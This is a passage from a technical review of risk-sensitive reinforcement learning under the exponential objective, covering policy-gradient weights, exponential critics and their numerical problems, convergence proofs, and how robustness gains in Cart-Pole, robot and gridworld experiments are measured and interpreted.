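A high effective sample size therefore does not prove that the estimate is good. If policy A happens to succeed in 20 episodes in a row, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 20, even though the batch contains none of the failures that matter most. A low value is a reliable warning, and the remedy is a larger batch or a β closer to zero.

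### Safer weights

The simplest improvement is to subtract the batch average of exp(βR) from each episode's exp(βR) before dividing by β. This average is not strictly a valid baseline because it includes the episode's own return. But *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* shows that, compared with averaging over only the other episodes, this only multiplies the average update by (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of episodes in the batch. A larger step size can offset this factor.

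Subtracting the mean still leaves the weights dependent on the level of the returns. Dividing by the mean solves that problem. Let m be the batch average of exp(βR). The normalised weight with 1 subtracted is

wᵢ = (1/β)(exp(βRᵢ)/m − 1).

This ratio estimates the weight in ∇J_β, and adding a constant to all returns no longer changes it. To avoid numerical overflow, code can first subtract the largest βR in the batch from every exponent, which leaves the ratio unchanged. The weights at β = −0.1 for three of the ten episodes above are as follows.

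| Weight | Return of 2 | Return of 7 | Return of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/β) exp(βR) | −8.19 | −4.97 | −3.68 |
| The same with the batch mean subtracted | −2.92 | 0.30 | 1.59 |
| Normalised, with 1 subtracted | −5.54 | 0.57 | 3.02 |
| Ordinary REINFORCE with the mean return as baseline | −4.70 | 0.30 | 3.30 |

With the normalised weights, good episodes again make their actions more probable. The weights resemble the ordinary ones, except that the worst episode counts for more and the best for less.

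Normalising introduces a small bias because m depends on the same episodes that it rescales. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar estimator for tasks that end in success or failure, weighting each successful attempt by one divided by the number of successes. The usual argument for baselines does not apply there, since the number of successes depends on every attempt. The paper instead subtracts the batch average of ∇ log π, which has an expected value of zero. Subtracting 1 from the normalised exponential weight makes the same correction, which reduces noise without adding further bias.

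Computing m from the other episodes in the batch removes the bias in the direction of the update. Because the episodes are independent, the average update is then exactly proportional to ∇J_β. But a single very bad episode can get an enormous weight, whereas exp(βRᵢ)/m can never exceed N if m includes the episode itself. For very negative β, accepting the bias may be better. Either way, the method needs more than one episode per batch, because with only one, m equals that episode's own exp(βR) and the weight is always zero.

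One can also subtract a baseline at each step. It may depend on anything before the action, so the weight at step t can be (1/β) exp(β · past rewards) × (exp(β · future rewards) − b(sₜ)). This weight keeps the factor for past rewards, which the reward-to-go shortcut drops.

### An algorithm with a convergence guarantee

None of these corrections guarantees that training converges. Noorani and colleagues argue that their algorithm converges to the best parameters when β is small enough. They assume that the gradient always points towards the optimum, which is generally false for neural networks. They also assume that the noise in each update is small compared with the progress made. With a constant step size, this second assumption fails near the optimum unless the noise vanishes there. A small β doesn't help, because the noise term contains 1/β².

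Moharrami, Murthy and colleagues (2022), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP*, prove convergence for a related objective. They consider processes that run for ever and minimise the long-run growth rate of the exponential cost,

Λ = lim (1/n) log E[exp(α · total cost over n steps)],

where α is positive. If rewards are negative costs and β = −α, this is the same as maximising the long-run average of J_β per step. There is no discounting, and the objective is risk-averse.

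The process has no episodes, so the algorithm creates them by choosing one state that the process keeps returning to. Each stretch between two visits serves as an episode, with the weight

H = exp(Σ (α · cost − Λ)).

The average of H is exactly 1 at the true Λ, so the algorithm can use H to estimate Λ. After each stretch, it raises its estimate if H was above 1 and lowers it if H was below 1. It also lowers the probability of the actions taken, in proportion to H. The running estimate of Λ serves the same purpose as the batch average m.

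This basic version can fail because H may have infinite variance. Suppose the process sometimes enters a bad state, stays there with probability 0.5 at each step, and multiplies H by 1.6 each step it stays. The probability of staying n steps shrinks like 0.5ⁿ while H grows like 1.6ⁿ, so their product shrinks like 0.8ⁿ and the mean of H is finite. But H² grows like 2.56ⁿ, so its product with the probability grows like 1.28ⁿ and the variance is infinite. The usual convergence proofs need a finite variance, and a user would not know in advance which values of α are small enough to keep it finite.

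Moharrami and colleagues therefore limit the weight. Simply cutting H off at a level M would create a kink in the objective, and their proof needs a smooth function. Above M, they replace H by

M (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24), where x = log(H/M).

These are the first five terms of the series for H, so the curve continues smoothly at M but then grows much more slowly than H. If H is 22,000 times M, the limited weight is about 640 times M. The algorithm can also cap the size of each parameter change without losing the guarantee.

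With a fixed M, the limited objective converges and its gradient goes to zero with probability 1. If M grows slowly enough as the step sizes shrink, the same holds for the true objective. The result covers processes with finitely many states in which every policy keeps returning to the chosen state. A policy where the gradient is zero need not be the best one. The proof shows that a suitable schedule for M exists but doesn't give a formula for it. In preliminary simulations, a simple schedule tied to the step size always worked, but Moharrami and colleagues had not shown that it meets their conditions.

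The guarantee does not cover speed, and the process can take a long time to return to one particular state. Guin and colleagues compared Moharrami and colleagues' algorithm with their own, which updates at every step using learned values, on grids where half of all moves did not go as intended. Safe moves had a mean cost of 7 with a standard deviation of 1, and risky moves had a mean cost of 5 with a standard deviation of 4. The two algorithms found similar policies on a grid with 9 states. With 100 states, Moharrami and colleagues' algorithm failed to reduce the exponential cost at α = 1, and with 10,000 states it failed at both α = 1 and α = 0.001. It also took 1.5 to 1.9 times as much computing time as Guin and colleagues' algorithm for the same 100 million steps.

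## Training with a learned value function

Risk-sensitive REINFORCE can update the policy only after an episode ends, whereas an actor-critic algorithm can update it after every step. An actor-critic algorithm trains a second model, the critic, to predict the return still to come, and the policy (the actor) learns from this prediction. Under the exponential objective, the critic has to predict an average of exponentials, which can be extremely large or extremely close to zero.

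### The multiplicative Bellman equation

An ordinary critic learns V(s), the mean reward-to-go from state s. By the Bellman equation, V(s) equals the average of r + γV(s′) over possible next transitions. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses this equation by moving V(s) a little towards r + γV(s′) after each transition.

For the exponential objective, take γ = 1 and let Z(s) be the average of exp(β × reward-to-go) from state s. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the current reward becomes a factor:

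Z(s, a) = exp(βr(s, a)) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Z(s′), and Z(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Z(s, a).

This is the multiplicative Bellman equation. Z equals 1 once the episode is over, and if every episode starts in the same state s₀, J_β is (1/β) log Z(s₀). Training an ordinary critic on the exponential of each reward gives an incorrect result, because the critic adds the exponentials.

Suppose policy A has one random transition, which leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. At β = −0.2, Z is 0.135 in the first state and 1 in the second. The probability-weighted average is 0.222, and −5 log 0.222 gives the correct J_β of 7.53. The agent needs to see only one next state at a time, because exp(βr)Z(s′) from a single transition is an unbiased estimate of Z(s, a).

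### Why the critic cannot learn the logarithm directly

It would be more convenient to learn V_β(s) = (1/β) log Z(s), which is in the same units as the return. Taking logarithms in the multiplicative equation gives

Q_β(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/β) log Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) exp(βV_β(s′)),

where Q_β(s, a) is the value of taking action a first. The average over next states is now inside the logarithm. With a single observed s′, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving r + V_β(s′). For policy A, this estimate is 10 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, so its average is 9, the ordinary mean return. A critic trained this way ignores risk in the transitions at every β.

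Using more next states per estimate reduces the bias but does not remove it. With two independent next states, the average estimate for policy A is 8.61, still well above 7.53. Thoppe and colleagues point out that multiplicative updates, which move Z(s, a) towards its target by a weighted geometric mean, also average logarithms and so fail for the same reason.

### Risk-sensitive actor-critic

Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, in *Exponential TD Learning* (2023), therefore trained a critic on Z itself. Their algorithm is called risk-sensitive actor-critic (R-AC). With policy parameters θ and critic parameters w, each step t of an episode goes as follows:

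1. In state s, draw an action a from the policy and observe the reward r and next state s′.
2. Compute the target y = exp(βr + γ log Z(s′; w)).
3. Compute the error δ = y − Z(s; w).
4. Update the policy: θ ← θ + αγᵗ (δ/β) ∇ log π(a | s; θ).
5. Update the critic: w ← w + ᾱγᵗ δ ∇Z(s; w), where ᾱ is the critic's step size.
6. Continue from s′.

Subtracting Z(s; w) in step 3 gives the policy update a valid baseline.

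Step 4 divides by β so that the update has the right sign when β is negative. In that case, a better-than-expected outcome makes y smaller than Z(s), so δ is negative. Dividing by β makes the product positive, and the action becomes more likely. Noorani and colleagues print 1/|β| there, and the 2023 paper has |β|. With either factor, an agent with negative β would learn to seek low returns. Their agents did learn to balance the pole at negative β, so the code probably has the right sign.

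The papers also differ on whether the actor or the critic should learn faster. *Exponential TD Learning* requires the actor's step size to become negligible relative to the critic's. This is the usual condition, because the critic has to keep up with a changing policy. The later paper describes the critic as the slower learner.

Like the reward-to-go shortcut in REINFORCE, R-AC leaves out the factor for past rewards, so it can fail in the same way when all states share one small network.

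### The approximation when γ is below 1

With discounting, the exact equation raises exp(β × reward-to-go from s′) to the power γ and then takes the average. R-AC takes the average first, which gives Z(s′), and then raises it to the power γ. Because y ↦ y^γ is concave, the average of the powers is never larger than the power of the average, so for a fixed policy, R-AC's equation has a solution at least as large as the true average.

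The earlier example of a delayed prize shows the size of the error. A prize of 40 arrives in two steps with probability 0.9, γ is 0.5 and β is −0.1. The true average of exp(βR) is 0.431, which corresponds to a value of 8.41. If the second transition determines whether the prize arrives, R-AC's equation gives 0.9 exp(−2) + 0.1 = 0.222 for the state just before it. The starting state then gets the square root of 0.222, or 0.471, which corresponds to a value of 7.53. Taking logarithms turns R-AC's equation into the one for recursive entropic risk, with γβ in place of β.

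Noorani and colleagues acknowledge the error and note that it vanishes at γ = 1, so they expect a good approximation when γ is close to 1. But the error can still be large in long episodes, because recursive risk penalizes late risks more than J_β does.

### How the exponentials overflow and vanish

In Cart-Pole with γ = 0.99, the value of a state lies between 0 and 100. The critic then has to output numbers like these:

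| β | Z for a state worth 10 | Z for a state worth 50 | Z for a state worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.000045 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| −0.1 | 0.37 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |
| −0.001 | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.905 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,000 |
| 1 | 22,000 | 5 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10⁴³ |

Neural networks usually compute in single precision, which cannot hold numbers above about 3 × 10³⁸, so the value of a good state overflows at β = 1. Even at values far below this limit, the squared error between Z and its target becomes enormous, and so does its gradient.

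At β = −1, the critic has the opposite problem. Almost all targets are close to zero, so a network that outputs nearly zero everywhere has almost no error and receives almost no gradient, even though its outputs barely distinguish a state worth 10 from one worth 100. A β closer to zero reduces the problem but does not remove it. At β = −0.1, adding 0.01 to the critic's output still changes the implied value of a state from 50 to 41, or from 100 to 46.

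Granados and Pacheco measured these effects in CartPole. They trained networks to predict Z at β = −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1, and compared them with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method that learns the ordinary mean return. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 units and trained for 200,000 steps, with 10% random actions. The predictions and gradients were almost zero at both negative values of β, and orders of magnitude larger than DQN's at both positive values. Only one of the four settings produced an optimal policy.

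(As printed, their training target uses the next action with the largest Z for both signs of β. For negative β, the best action has the smallest Z. Their repaired critic has the same misprint but learned well at negative β, so the code probably takes the minimum there.)

Noorani and colleagues report successful Cart-Pole runs for R-AC, which is consistent with this failure because they used β = −0.001 and β = 0.005. At these values, Z stays between 0.90 and 1.65, so nothing overflows or vanishes, but the objective also barely differs from that of ordinary training. When returns lie between 0 and 100, J_β differs from the mean return by at most 1.25 at β = −0.001 and 6.25 at β = 0.005.

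### Storing the logarithm and limiting the gradient

Granados and Pacheco's own algorithm, risk-sensitive exponential actor-critic (rsEAC), keeps the squared error between exponentials but changes how the computer calculates it. The network outputs x = log Z(s, a), so x/β is its estimate of Q_β(s, a). Let y now be the logarithm of the target, βr plus the network's output for the next state. Apart from a constant, the gradient of the squared error (eˣ − eʸ)² is

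eˣ(eˣ − eʸ) ∇x.

The factor ∇x has an ordinary size, but the factor in front of it can overflow or vanish. Taking out the larger of eˣ and eʸ turns that factor into e^m f(x, y), where m = x + max(x, y) and

f(x, y) = 1 − exp(y − x) if x ≥ y, and exp(x − y) − 1 otherwise.

The value of f always lies between −1 and 1, so only e^m can become too large. The algorithm first subtracts a constant z from every m in the batch, which rescales all gradients equally. This constant is the largest m if β is positive and the smallest if β is negative. The algorithm then clips m − z to the range from −c to c, with c = 5 in the robot experiments.

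Suppose a batch at β = −1 contains two transitions, one with x = −100 and y = −99 and the other with x = −10 and y = −9. For both, f is −0.63. The original gradient factors are about −2 × 10⁻⁸⁷ and −4 × 10⁻⁹, so the first rounds to zero in single precision. Subtracting z = −199 from the exponents gives 0 and 180, and clipping reduces the 180 to 5. The final factors are −0.63 and −94, so the critic can learn from both transitions.

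With the repaired critic, agents learned optimal policies in CartPole under all four settings, and their value estimates came close to DQN's. The task is deterministic, so the agents faced no risk and the best policy is the same for every β. The result therefore shows that training became stable, but it doesn't show how the agents respond to risk.

Clipping can make the critic's estimate wrong. The critic averages exponentials instead of logarithms because e^m differs between good and bad outcomes. If all the transitions from a state reach the upper limit, they get equal weight, and the critic settles where the average of f is zero. With symmetric noise, such as normally distributed rewards, that point is the ordinary mean. For policy A at β = −0.2, it is 9.50, which is above both the mean of 9 and the correct value of 7.53.

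Clipping can take effect when the states in a batch differ widely in value. Since m is about twice βQ_β, clipping at c = 5 starts once the values in a batch span more than about 2.5/|β|. That is 250 units of return at β = −0.01 and 2.5 units at β = −1. For negative β, clipping affects the states with the lowest values, which a cautious agent most needs to value correctly.

### A gradient weighted by tilted dynamics

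The actor in rsEAC is deterministic: a network μ(s; θ) outputs one action for each state, such as a set of motor forces. For undiscounted returns, Granados and Pacheco prove that

∇J_β = Σₛ ρ*(s) ∇μ(s; θ) ∇ₐQ_β(s, a), evaluated at a = μ(s; θ),

with an integral in place of the sum if states are continuous. The gradient moves each action in the direction that increases Q_β. The weight ρ*(s) is the expected number of visits to state s under tilted dynamics, where the probability of moving to s′ is proportional to P(s′ | s, a) exp(βV_β(s′)). The theorem tilts the starting states in the same way.

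For policy A at β = −0.2, the tilted probability of failure is 45%, while the actual probability is 10%. Actions the agent takes after a failure would therefore have about 4.5 times as much weight in the gradient as they would if weighted by their actual frequency.

Granados and Pacheco prove a similar formula for policies that choose actions at random, but its weight also contains the factor exp(β(Q_β(s, a) − V_β(s))), which can itself become numerically unstable. They use the deterministic version partly because it doesn't have this factor.

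The practical algorithm, rsEAC, departs from the theorem in two ways. It trains on states from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, and weights them by how often they occur there instead of by ρ*. It also ignores an effect of the policy on future values that is hard to estimate from old data. As a result, the tilted weighting of states is lost, and the attitude to risk enters only through the critic's values. Granados and Pacheco prove that a small enough step in the resulting approximate direction does not lower the value of any state if the policy has separate parameters for each state, which a neural network does not have.

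The rest of the algorithm comes from TD3, a widely used method for continuous actions that trains two critics and uses the lower of their two value estimates. Because the rsEAC critics store β times the value, the lower value is the larger output when β is negative. The paper's equations account for this, but its pseudocode takes the smaller output for both signs of β. The pseudocode also subtracts the policy gradient instead of adding it, so the equations are the better guide for reimplementing the method. The algorithm adds a discount factor for stability in long episodes, and this discounting brings back R-AC's approximation.

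### A gridworld with a cliff

Granados and Pacheco first tested the multiplicative equation without a neural network, on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent walks from a start to a goal past a cliff. The reward is −1 for each move and −10 for a fall, which ends the episode. With probability 0.2, the agent moves to a random neighbouring square instead of the chosen one. The algorithm stored Z for every state and action in a table and trained for 50,000 episodes, with γ = 0.85 and 10% of actions chosen at random.

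At β = −1 the agent learned a longer path away from the cliff, and at β = 1 it took the shortest path along the edge. At β = 0.1 it behaved like a risk-neutral agent. At β = −10 the values in the table exploded, and the agent could not reach the goal.

Granados and Pacheco treat this last result as a numerical failure, and one immediate fall does contribute exp(100) to an average. Another possible explanation is excessive caution. With γ = 0.85, the total penalty for wandering forever is at most 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7, which is less than the penalty for an early fall. An agent that is averse enough to risk may therefore correctly prefer never to approach a goal near the cliff. Naskar and colleagues' agent did find a safe route at β = −10, but in a different cliff grid, where the penalty for a fall was 30.

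### A pendulum and three simulated robots

The next test used a version of Cart-Pole with continuous forces and gave the agent a risk to respond to. Whenever the cart was more than 0.01 to the right of the centre, Granados and Pacheco added normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to the reward. The noise doesn't change the mean return, so an ordinary agent has no reason to avoid this region. In the exponential objective, noise with variance σ² changes the value of a step by βσ²/2. A noisy step is therefore worth 0.5 less than one without noise at β = −1, and 0.5 more at β = 1.

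Over five random seeds, rsEAC achieved high returns at both β = −1 and β = 1. It avoided the noisy region at β = −1 and preferred it at β = 1. R-AC had numerical problems at both settings, earned low returns and was neither clearly risk-averse nor clearly risk-seeking.

The main experiments used three simulated robots: Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant. Each robot earned the same reward for speed in either direction, but one direction led into a region with noisy rewards. The noise had a standard deviation of 10 for Swimmer (at positions above 0.5) and HalfCheetah (below −3), and 7 for Ant (above 0.5). The robots could observe their position. Granados and Pacheco trained each algorithm for a million steps with ten random seeds and evaluated it over 20 episodes after every 10,000 steps.

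The candidate values of β were −0.05, −0.01 and −0.0025 for rsEAC, and −1, −0.1, −0.05 and −0.01 for R-AC. For the same variance σ², the term βσ²/2 is 400 times as large in magnitude at β = −1 as at β = −0.0025.

| β | Loss per noisy step, Swimmer and HalfCheetah | Loss per noisy step, Ant | Available to |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.0025 | 0.125 | 0.06 | rsEAC |
| −0.01 | 0.5 | 0.25 | both |
| −0.05 | 2.5 | 1.2 | both |
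| −0.1 | 5 | 2.5 | R-AC |
| −1 | 50 | 24.5 | R-AC |

The comparison also included two methods that use other measures of risk. Mean-variance policy iteration (MVPI) penalises the variance of individual rewards, and the mean Gini deviation method (MG) penalises the Gini deviation of returns, a measure of their spread. All the actor-critic methods used TD3 and the same network architecture.

rsEAC spent little time in the noisy regions, and its average returns were comparable to those of the other methods. It outperformed R-AC on all three robots. Its final performance was similar to MVPI's overall and better on Ant, which has the most complex body. Granados and Pacheco present these results as learning curves, without a table of final returns.

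The results are good evidence that a neural network can learn risk-averse behaviour from this objective in fairly complex tasks. The evidence about why rsEAC beat R-AC is weaker. R-AC could not use β = −0.0025, the mildest setting and the one least likely to cause numerical trouble. rsEAC also differs from R-AC in several ways, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of storing the logarithm from those of normalising and clipping. Because every method compared was risk-averse, the results do not show how much return the robots lost by avoiding the noise.

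Granados and Pacheco name three limitations. Their measures may not stabilise training in every setting, and users have to tune β for each task. There is also no guarantee on regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with following the best policy.

### Q-learning with convergence guarantees

None of these experiments comes with a proof that the critic reaches the right values. Thoppe and colleagues prove convergence to the right values for two forms of Q-learning that store a separate value for every state and action. Q-learning learns the values of the best policy directly, without a separate actor. The proofs cover risk-averse agents with a discount factor below 1.

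The simpler method is close to R-AC's critic. After each transition, it updates one entry of the table:

Z(s, a) ← Z(s, a) + α [exp(βr) (minₐ′ Z(s′, a′))^γ − Z(s, a)].

It takes the minimum because the best action has the smallest Z when β is negative.

The other method keeps two tables, g(s, a) and Q(s, a). It uses g(s, a) to average exp(βr + βγ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)) over many transitions, and moves Q(s, a) towards (1/β) log g(s, a). It has to update g much faster than Q so that the average is nearly up to date when the logarithm is taken. This solves the bias problem without requiring several next states at once.

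In the example with a 1% risk of permanent losses, the simpler method makes the risky action look better until the agent has experienced the bad outcome. At β = −1/9, the correct Z for the safe action is 1, but until then the table's entries tend towards about 0.33 for the risky action and 0.37 for the safe one. Once the table has the correct value for the bad state, each bad outcome contributes about 19,700 to the average, which brings Z for the risky action to about 198 and its value to −47.6. If the agent tries the risky action 100 times, there is a 37% chance that it never sees the bad outcome.

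Thoppe and colleagues prove that both methods converge to a unique solution with probability 1. This holds if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the starting values lie within certain limits, and the agent's visits settle into a stable pattern quickly enough.

The proof for the two-table method relies on an exact update multiplying the largest error in Q by at most γ. In the one-table method, errors shrink this way only on a logarithmic scale, while the updates are additive, so the proof instead tracks the largest and smallest ratios between the table's entries and their correct values. If every entry is too large by a factor of c, an exact update reduces that factor to c^γ, so both ratios tend to 1 with repeated updates. This can be slow, since at γ = 0.99 one full update only reduces a factor of 100 to 95.5.

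They also prove a convergence rate for the two-table method, assuming a simulator that draws state-action pairs independently and gives every pair a positive probability. After n updates, the expected error is at most a constant times n^(−b/2), where the user can choose b just below 1, so quadrupling the number of updates roughly halves the bound. For the one-table method, they prove a similar rate only for a simplified problem with a single number to learn.

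The solution that both methods reach is the best value under recursive entropic risk. Thoppe and colleagues wrongly equate this value with the optimal exponential utility of the discounted return. They correctly prove that, for a fixed policy, the solution is never below the true average of exp(βR). They also claim that it is never above that average, but for the delayed prize the solution is 0.471 and the true average is 0.431.

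## Testing whether the trained agent is more robust

Even if a critic's values are correct, they apply only to the training environment. Finding out whether the agent can balance a longer pole or land in a stronger wind requires testing it under those conditions. Papers use "robust" for several measurements, some of which don't involve a changed environment.

### Three kinds of variation

A trained agent's returns vary between episodes, between training runs, and between the training and test environments. Training runs differ because a different random seed gives the same algorithm different starting network weights and different experience, so it may end with a different policy. Returns can be consistent across episodes and training runs but still change greatly in a new environment. For example, ten training runs might all produce a policy that never drops a pole of length 0.5, the length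 used in training, but always drops one of length 0.7.

Noorani, Baras and Johansson (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive RL Using Sampling-Based Expectation-Maximization*, measured how much results varied between episodes when Cart-Pole was left unchanged after training. They trained a risk-neutral, a risk-averse (β = −0.01) and a risk-seeking (β = 0.01) agent for 1,000 episodes each, then tested each for 500 episodes of at most 200 steps. All three averaged close to 200 steps in training. In the test, the risk-neutral agent failed to pass 150 steps in 10 episodes, the risk-averse agent in 1 and the risk-seeking agent in 2.

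The difference between 10 failures and 1 is probably real for these two agents. If they were equally likely to fail, 11 failures would split at least this unevenly only about 1% of the time. But playing more episodes with the same agents would not show how another training run would turn out. Failures also became rarer with both positive and negative β, which is hard to explain by the agents' attitude to risk.

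### Conditional value at risk

To define CVaR exactly, let q(u) be the smallest return x for which P(R ≤ x) is at least u. Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, gives the definition

CVaR_p = (1/p) ∫₀ᵖ q(u) du,

so CVaR_0.1 is the average over the worst 10% of the distribution.

Noorani and colleagues use a simpler formula, the average of all returns at or below q(p). They note that it is correct only if the probability of a return exactly equal to q(p) is zero. This condition often fails in Cart-Pole, because all successful episodes have the same return. Suppose an agent scores 200 in 95% of episodes and 100 in the rest. Half of the worst tenth of episodes then score 100 and half score 200, so CVaR_0.1 is 150. But q(0.1) is 200, so the simpler formula averages all episodes and gives 195.

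They also report CVaR_0.9 to describe the upper tail, but they define it as the average of the worst 90% of returns. That average leaves out the best 10%, so it describes the upper tail poorly.

What CVaR measures depends on which results go into it. Noorani and colleagues computed it over ten independent training and testing runs, which mixes variation between episodes with variation between agents. Suppose nine agents always score 200 and the tenth always scores 50. Over all their episodes, CVaR_0.1 is 50. It is also 50 if every agent scores 50 in a tenth of its episodes and 200 in the rest. A user can find the one bad agent with a few test episodes and discard it, but discarding agents doesn't help if they all fail occasionally.

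Neither number measures robustness to a changed environment. That requires the returns of the same agents in at least two environments.

### The Cart-Pole and Acrobot tests

Noorani and colleagues tested the trained agent's robustness on the control problems Cart-Pole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander. In Lunar Lander, the agent has to land a simulated rocket in a marked area despite wind and turbulence.

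| Task and algorithm | β | Training environment | Test environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole, REINFORCE | −0.1, 0, 0.1 | Pole length 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Cart-Pole, actor-critic | −0.01, −0.005, −0.001, 0, 0.005, 0.01 | Pole length 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Acrobot, REINFORCE | −0.1, 0, 0.1 | First link 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Acrobot, actor-critic | −0.01, 0, 0.1 | First link 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Lunar Lander, actor-critic | −0.01, 0, 0.01 | Wind strength 5 | 10 and 15 |

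The Cart-Pole and Acrobot agents trained for 2,000 episodes, with ten random seeds per setting, and were then tested for 1,000 episodes. The exception was the risk-neutral actor-critic on Cart-Pole, which needed 5,000 training episodes to perform similarly to the others. The policy networks had one hidden layer, with 16 units for Cart-Pole and 64 for Acrobot.

With REINFORCE on Cart-Pole, the mean and both CVaR values were about the same for all three settings of β at the training length, but they differed when the pole's length changed. The risk-neutral agents did very well at lengths near 0.5, but their CVaR_0.1 fell quickly at other lengths. Both risk-sensitive versions stayed stable over a wider range of lengths, and this range was widest at β = −0.1.

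The actor-critic results were similar. Mean returns differed little at the training length, but the risk-neutral agents' CVaR_0.1 fell as the pole got longer. Positive values of β helped slightly, and negative values much more. Noorani and colleagues also varied β between −0.01 and 0.01 at pole lengths of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Negative values gave more stable behaviour throughout, and the exact value made little difference.

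On Acrobot, the REINFORCE agents that learned the task had similar mean returns, and the risk-averse ones were again the most robust to changes in the link's length. For the actor-critic, Noorani and colleagues report a benefit only for small changes. It is unclear which agents these results describe, because the robustness plots are labelled β = −0.001 and 0.005 instead of the values given for training.

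The Lunar Lander results are more about learning than robustness. After 1,750 training episodes, the risk-averse agents landed well, the risk-seeking agents landed poorly and the risk-neutral agents had not learned to land at all. Because the risk-neutral agents could not land in the training wind, testing them in a stronger wind cannot measure how much performance they would lose.

### Why the objective cannot explain the Cart-Pole result

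The exponential objective scores all policies that always keep the pole up equally. The small network can apparently represent such a policy, since Noorani and colleagues report optimal training performance for their risk-averse actor-critic. The KL guarantee also does not cover a change in the pole's length. The gain in robustness must therefore depend on which of these policies training reaches, or on how close it gets to one.

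The values of β support the same conclusion. At β = −0.001, J_β is always close to the mean return. Once an agent balances for about 160 steps in every episode, its discounted returns all lie between 80 and 100, so J_β differs from the mean return by at most 0.05. Yet Noorani and colleagues saw a clear gain in robustness at this β.

The risk-sensitive agent's policy receives quite different updates from those in ordinary training, even though the objective is almost the same. The critic predicts the exponential Z, and the policy update divides the critic's error by β. At β = −0.001, an error of 0.01 in Z is equivalent to an error of about 10 in the return. It is unknown whether this explains the robustness, but this could be tested by giving a risk-neutral agent a critic with the same scaling.

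Positive β also helped, which is hard to explain by caution. Noorani and colleagues suggest that a risk-seeking objective can speed up convergence to good policies under some learning rates and sequences of exploratory actions. They add that researchers often select the best-performing runs, which can make risk-seeking agents look less variable. Both suggestions concern training and selection, not the optimum of the objective.

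Research on entropy regularisation, another change to the objective, shows how much such training effects can matter. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus for choosing actions at random, usually to encourage exploration. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) reports tests on a simulated pendulum and a hopping robot, in which researchers trained agents without noise and then disturbed their actions. Agents trained with a larger bonus avoided failure more reliably but had lower returns. The proposed reason is that the bonus steers agents away from states in which many actions lead to failure.

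The effect varies between systems. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents controlling two chaotic systems. Robustness to noise kept improving as the entropy bonus grew on the Lorenz system, but on the other system it improved up to a point and then got worse. Even a real effect on Cart-Pole may therefore not carry over to another task.

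### Learning rates and the number of runs

Noorani and colleagues chose the learning rates by looking at learning curves for five rates with REINFORCE and four with the actor-critic. This is common practice, but it can introduce bias because the person choosing knows which curve belongs to which method. It also favours rates that work well in the training environment. Two rates with equally good curves could produce policies that perform differently at a pole length of 0.7, so part of the apparent effect of β could come from the learning rate.

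The unequal training lengths also make the comparison harder to interpret. The extra 3,000 episodes helped the risk-neutral actor-critic catch up in the training environment, but they may also have made its policy more specialised to a pole of length 0.5. Comparing all the agents after either 2,000 or 5,000 episodes would have shown whether training length mattered.

Ten runs are also few for judging a method by its worst results. If an algorithm produces a fragile agent in 10% of runs, ten runs will include no fragile agent 35% of the time. If two identical algorithms of this kind were compared with ten runs each, there would be a 45% chance that only one showed any fragile agents. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) notes that estimates of low quantiles are generally less accurate because they rest on fewer samples. The 1,000 test episodes do not help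 here, because they make the measurement of each agent more precise but do not add agents.

The pattern was consistent across values of β and between the two algorithms, which makes chance a less likely explanation. These risk-averse algorithms probably did produce more robust Cart-Pole agents, but it is reasonable to doubt that risk aversion was the reason.

### Comparisons with randomised training data

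Users who want a robust agent have alternatives to the exponential objective, so outperforming ordinary training is only weak evidence for choosing it. Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, compared an agent based on entropic risk with two alternatives. The agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid for 200 steps, collecting items that appear at random and carrying them one at a time to a fixed target. It receives a reward of −1 for each move and 15 for each delivery. The researchers used one spatial distribution of items for training, then tested on that distribution and eleven others.

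All the agents used versions of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with built-in entropy regularisation. Enders and colleagues measured each agent's improvement over a simple greedy rule, then divided it by the improvement of a risk-neutral SAC agent trained on the test distribution.

| Training method | Share of the achievable improvement on shifted distributions |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral SAC | 20% |
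| Entropic risk, β = −2 | 53% |
| SAC with lasting entropy regularisation | 60% |
| SAC with at least 40% of training items placed uniformly at random | About 60–80% |

The entropic agent was much more robust than the risk-neutral one, but randomising the training data worked better still. Randomisation requires a simulator that the user can alter and some idea of what to vary. The entropic agent needs neither, and it did better than the entropy-regularised agent on the training distribution. In a weighted average of the two scores, it came out ahead of entropy regularisation once the training distribution had a weight of at least 37%. Combining the two methods brought no further gain. (Entropy regularisation is also no general substitute for risk aversion. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that it can make risk-averse performance arbitrarily worse.)

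However, the practical algorithm does not optimise J_β. Enders and colleagues first tried a critic that predicts exponentials, but it was numerically unstable. Its replacement predicts ordinary values from a single observed next state in each update, so the agent is averse to the randomness of its own next action but not to randomness in the transitions. It is therefore neutral towards the risk of where items appear, which is what changes in the test. Its robustness may have the same source as that of entropy-regularised agents, since both methods can discourage states in which a random action can greatly reduce the return.

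The risk-averse agent also had a higher mean return than the risk-neutral one on the training distribution, so the risk-neutral agent had not found the policy that maximizes mean return. Enders and colleagues attribute the difference to lower variance during training. If they are right, better training could also explain some of the gain in the shifted environments, as in Cart-Pole.

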